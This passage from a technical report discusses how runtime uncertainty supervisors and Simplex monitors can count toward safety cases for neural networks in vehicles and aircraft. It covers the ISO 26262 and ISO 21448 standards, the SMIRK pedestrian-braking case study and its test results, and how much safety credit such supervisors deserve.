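A detection rate for a fixed window isn't enough to support the premise about timing, because the time available depends on the speed, the road and the fallback. The developer should test the whole system with the fallback switched on and count the accidents it prevents, as Terrosi and colleagues did when they replayed crashes with the monitor's braking switched on.

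A fallback may work for one vehicle and fail for a fleet, as happened with remote helpers during the San Francisco blackout. The developer therefore needs to test the whole fleet and also do a hazard analysis of the fallback itself that covers every place where the supervisor might reject an input.

Shared causes of failure raise a more basic doubt when the supervisor is also a neural network. If one network supervises another, Henriksson and colleagues asked in 2019, "has anything been gained from a safety perspective?" They called the problem a catch-22, but added that engineers often use two independently built components for the same job. The second network can reduce risk even though it is no easier to inspect than the first, but the developer has to measure how often both fail together. Adding a third network to check the second would raise the same question.

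The premise about updates takes the most work to support, because the developer has to repeat the tests each time the network is retrained. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to keep learning as the network changes. Before the monitor trains on a new example, it predicts whether the network got that example wrong, which gives a running measure of the monitor's accuracy. A drop in accuracy would be a sign that the monitor no longer fits the network. However, training the monitor changes it too, so evidence about the old version doesn't fully apply to the new one.

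### What standards and regulators require

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. Engineers derive safety goals from the hazards of the whole vehicle and give each goal an integrity level from A to D (the strictest). They then turn these goals into requirements for individual components, one of which may be a neural network. Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that no technique can make a network safe by itself, because safety is a property of the whole system.

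An uncertainty supervisor can be compared to what engineers call a safety mechanism, which detects a fault while the system is running and triggers a reaction. ISO 26262 calls the share of faults that such a mechanism detects its "diagnostic coverage", which is close to a detection rate. On this view, a supervisor counts toward the safety argument in proportion to its measured coverage. Engineers then work out whether the system reaches its integrity level or needs further measures.

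One difficulty is that engineers mostly use such mechanisms against random hardware faults. Software faults are systematic, since the same input and internal state always give the same result. Standards deal with them mainly by prescribing how to develop and test the software. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks are software but fail in a way that looks random, because shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the output. The comparison is limited because a random hardware fault usually affects one car, while every copy of a network makes the same mistake on the same image.

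ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example because the system cannot see well enough in fog. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the standard's process in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. If too much risk remains, they have to modify the system. They could do this by adding a supervisor, whose rejections could also reveal unknown scenarios. Borg and colleagues note that each organisation decides how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

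ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and indicators that show during operation whether the claims in that case still hold, but it doesn't set a pass mark for safety. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that standards and guidelines provided only high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation. A developer who claims that a supervisor reduces risk tenfold therefore has to justify that figure with its own evidence.

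In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

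An earlier study by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, included out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation in its safety assessment, and looked at runtime monitoring for a network that detects other aircraft. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about a network. This is also the hard step in using a supervisor's detection rate as evidence.

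### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Borg and colleagues believe that theirs is the first complete and open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system. The system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Its operating conditions are narrow: rural roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. It works in five steps:

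1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, the supervisor, an autoencoder, tries to reproduce the part of the image inside the network's box. It rejects the detection if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.
4. A set of simple rules checks that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
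5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

After a rejection, the car does not brake and the driver stays in control. Most of the fallbacks described earlier slow or stop the vehicle instead.

The design follows from the team's hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team therefore required that the system "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". In the safety case, the supervisor is the evidence that the system meets this requirement.

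*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier description of SMIRK, states that the supervisor reduces the hazards of missed pedestrians. In the 2022 design it cannot do this, because it runs only after the network has detected a pedestrian and can only cancel that detection.

The team trained the network on simulated images of three adults in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, and on cubes and pyramids, for which the car should not brake. The table gives the main results.

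| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The network alone had too many false positives, and the supervisor solved this by rejecting every cube and pyramid. Within 80 metres, false positives fell from 330 to 23, but missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. That is nine extra misses for each false positive removed. The ratio would differ on a real road, because 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian.

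Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. The three pedestrians went through identical scenarios, so each appears in about a third of the images at that distance. The miss rate for the worker was therefore a little over 8%, above the 7% limit that the team applied to all pedestrians together. The paper reports separate checks of the limits for children but not for the worker.

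Nobody in the training images wore work clothes, which probably explains these rejections. If so, the supervisor was working as intended, since it rejected input that did not resemble the training data. Yet the network had recognised the worker in nearly all of these images. Guérin and colleagues described this weakness of out-of-distribution detection, which can reject correct predictions. Here, such a rejection means that the car may not brake for a person.

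The written requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more images in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. With the supervisor, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, compared with 0.13% without it. This exceeds the written limit, but the paper counts it as a pass because its results table uses a limit of 3%. Repeated misses matter less than usual in SMIRK because, after a single wrong rejection by the supervisor, the system keeps rejecting the object whatever later images show.

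The tests of the complete system gave better results. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Four of the drives featured the construction worker, and the car braked in all of them, so the single-image results do not show how often the complete system would fail to brake. In 13 drives towards a plain shape, the car never braked. The team repeated all 38 drives with small random changes, and the system passed again. But even if all 26 drives towards a shape were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of ghost braking is below about 11%.

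The team reports other limits of SMIRK's supervisor. It is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, because at that range it cannot reliably tell a cylinder from a person. The tests used plain shapes, not the animals and traffic cones that might cause ghost braking on a real road. Borg and colleagues say SMIRK should never control a real vehicle.

The safety case therefore supports a narrow claim, that the supervisor prevents braking for simple shapes in one simulator. It depends on an attentive driver as the fallback, and in a driverless car nobody could brake for a pedestrian whom the supervisor had rejected. Updates would also be a problem, because the 2021 description includes a plan for a later version that retrains its networks every night to suit each car. The developers would then need new evidence for each car after every retraining.

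### Simplex designs

The computer scientist Lui Sha introduced the Simplex design for control systems. A complex controller does the driving or flying, and a monitor switches to a backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. The safety claim rests on the monitor and backup, which are simple enough for engineers to verify. As long as they work within their stated limits, the system remains safe however the complex controller fails, so the developer does not need to know what share of that controller's errors an uncertainty score would detect.

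Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for detecting obstacles, called Perception Simplex. A conventional algorithm groups the points that a lidar measures into objects. The engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall only within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² could stop in that distance from at most about 46 mph, even if it began braking at once. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

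The verified monitor is also overcautious. It has no information about lane positions, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. A neural network can supply that information, but Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178C as prohibiting a safety layer from using unverified network outputs.

They propose relaxing this rule to let the monitor use network outputs, such as lane positions, that neither feed into the network's obstacle detector nor depend on it. They exclude outputs that the obstacle detector relies on because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor. They also exclude outputs that depend on the detector because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

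With this restriction, they prove that the car is still safe if the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector works. If both fail, the risk depends on the probabilities that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe action (f₁), that a missed obstacle does so (f₂), and that a lane error misleads the monitor (f₃). The last column of the table gives an invented example with f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

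| Design | Chance of an unsafe action if both detectors fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Monitor without lane positions | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Monitor with lane positions | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because neither design's guarantees cover it. They argue that a car needs correct lane positions in any case, just as it needs working brakes. But a lane error could make the monitor ignore an obstacle straight ahead, which could not happen before. The two detectors may also fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests, since here it means only that neither output feeds into the other. In the main experiments, both outputs came from a single driving model that uses the same camera and lidar, so one bad image could affect both.

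In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers made the driving model miss a parked obstacle and ran each test ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time without a monitor and stopped every time with either monitor. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished its route in only one of ten runs with the older monitor, compared with seven with the monitor that used lane positions.

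The proposal also lets the monitor send information back to the network, so that the network can plan a new path around an obstacle instead of stopping. With this link, the car finished 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator. The researchers have not yet tested both links in one system.

The guarantee applies only if the sensors work and obstacles are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also covers only whether an obstacle is there, not what it is. Nobody has a comparable rule for telling a stop sign from a speed limit sign, so uncertainty scores still have a role in tasks like that.

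The two approaches can work together. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Testing would identify likely failures and help set the monitor's thresholds. A network would also output "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high, so other components do not treat a guess as a fact. In such a system, an uncertainty score could trigger the backup early, and the safety claim would still hold if the score missed an error.

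### How much credit to give

Without a verified monitor, the developer has to decide how much of the safety claim should rest on the supervisor. The table compares three positions.

| Position | What rests on the supervisor | Evidence needed | Effect of more misses than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main barrier | Most of the safety claim | High detection rates for every dangerous kind of error | The claim fails |
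| Supporting measure | A limited reduction in risk | A cautious lower limit on the share of accidents prevented | The claim weakens by a limited amount |
| Source of field data | None of the safety claim | Records and labels from operation | The developer finds weaknesses more slowly |

The argument for making the supervisor a main barrier is that some networks will never be accurate enough alone. Henriksson and colleagues believed that a convincing safety argument for deep learning requires some form of runtime supervision. Using the supervisor as a main barrier can work for the form-reading machine, because a clerk is always available, a short delay does no harm, and the developer can use labelled digits to guarantee a maximum error rate among accepted predictions. For a car on a fast road, the supervisor would have to miss very few errors of any dangerous kind, and the developer would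 have to show this again after each update.

Giving the supervisor limited credit is closer to how Aravantinos and Schlicht use diagnostic coverage. Salvi and colleagues also treat their monitor as an addition to safety work done before deployment. The credit might be small. SelfOracle detected 405 of 526 failures in simulation. Even if those failures were independent and typical of real driving, the developer could be 95% confident only that it detects at least 74% of such failures, which supports claiming less than a fourfold reduction. If the target were one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the rest of the system would still have to achieve about one in 26 million hours on its own. Late alarms and failed fallbacks would reduce the credit further.

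Using the supervisor only to collect data is the easiest position to defend, because the safety argument does not depend on its detection rate. However, the developer then can't claim credit for accidents the supervisor would prevent. Even without that credit, the developer has to include the supervisor in the hazard analysis if it can operate the brakes, or cancel braking as in SMIRK, because its false alarms can cause accidents.

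For driving, limited credit seems justified only when the developer has evidence for all six premises. Until then, the supervisor can run silently, so its mistakes do no harm while the developer collects the failures needed to evaluate it.
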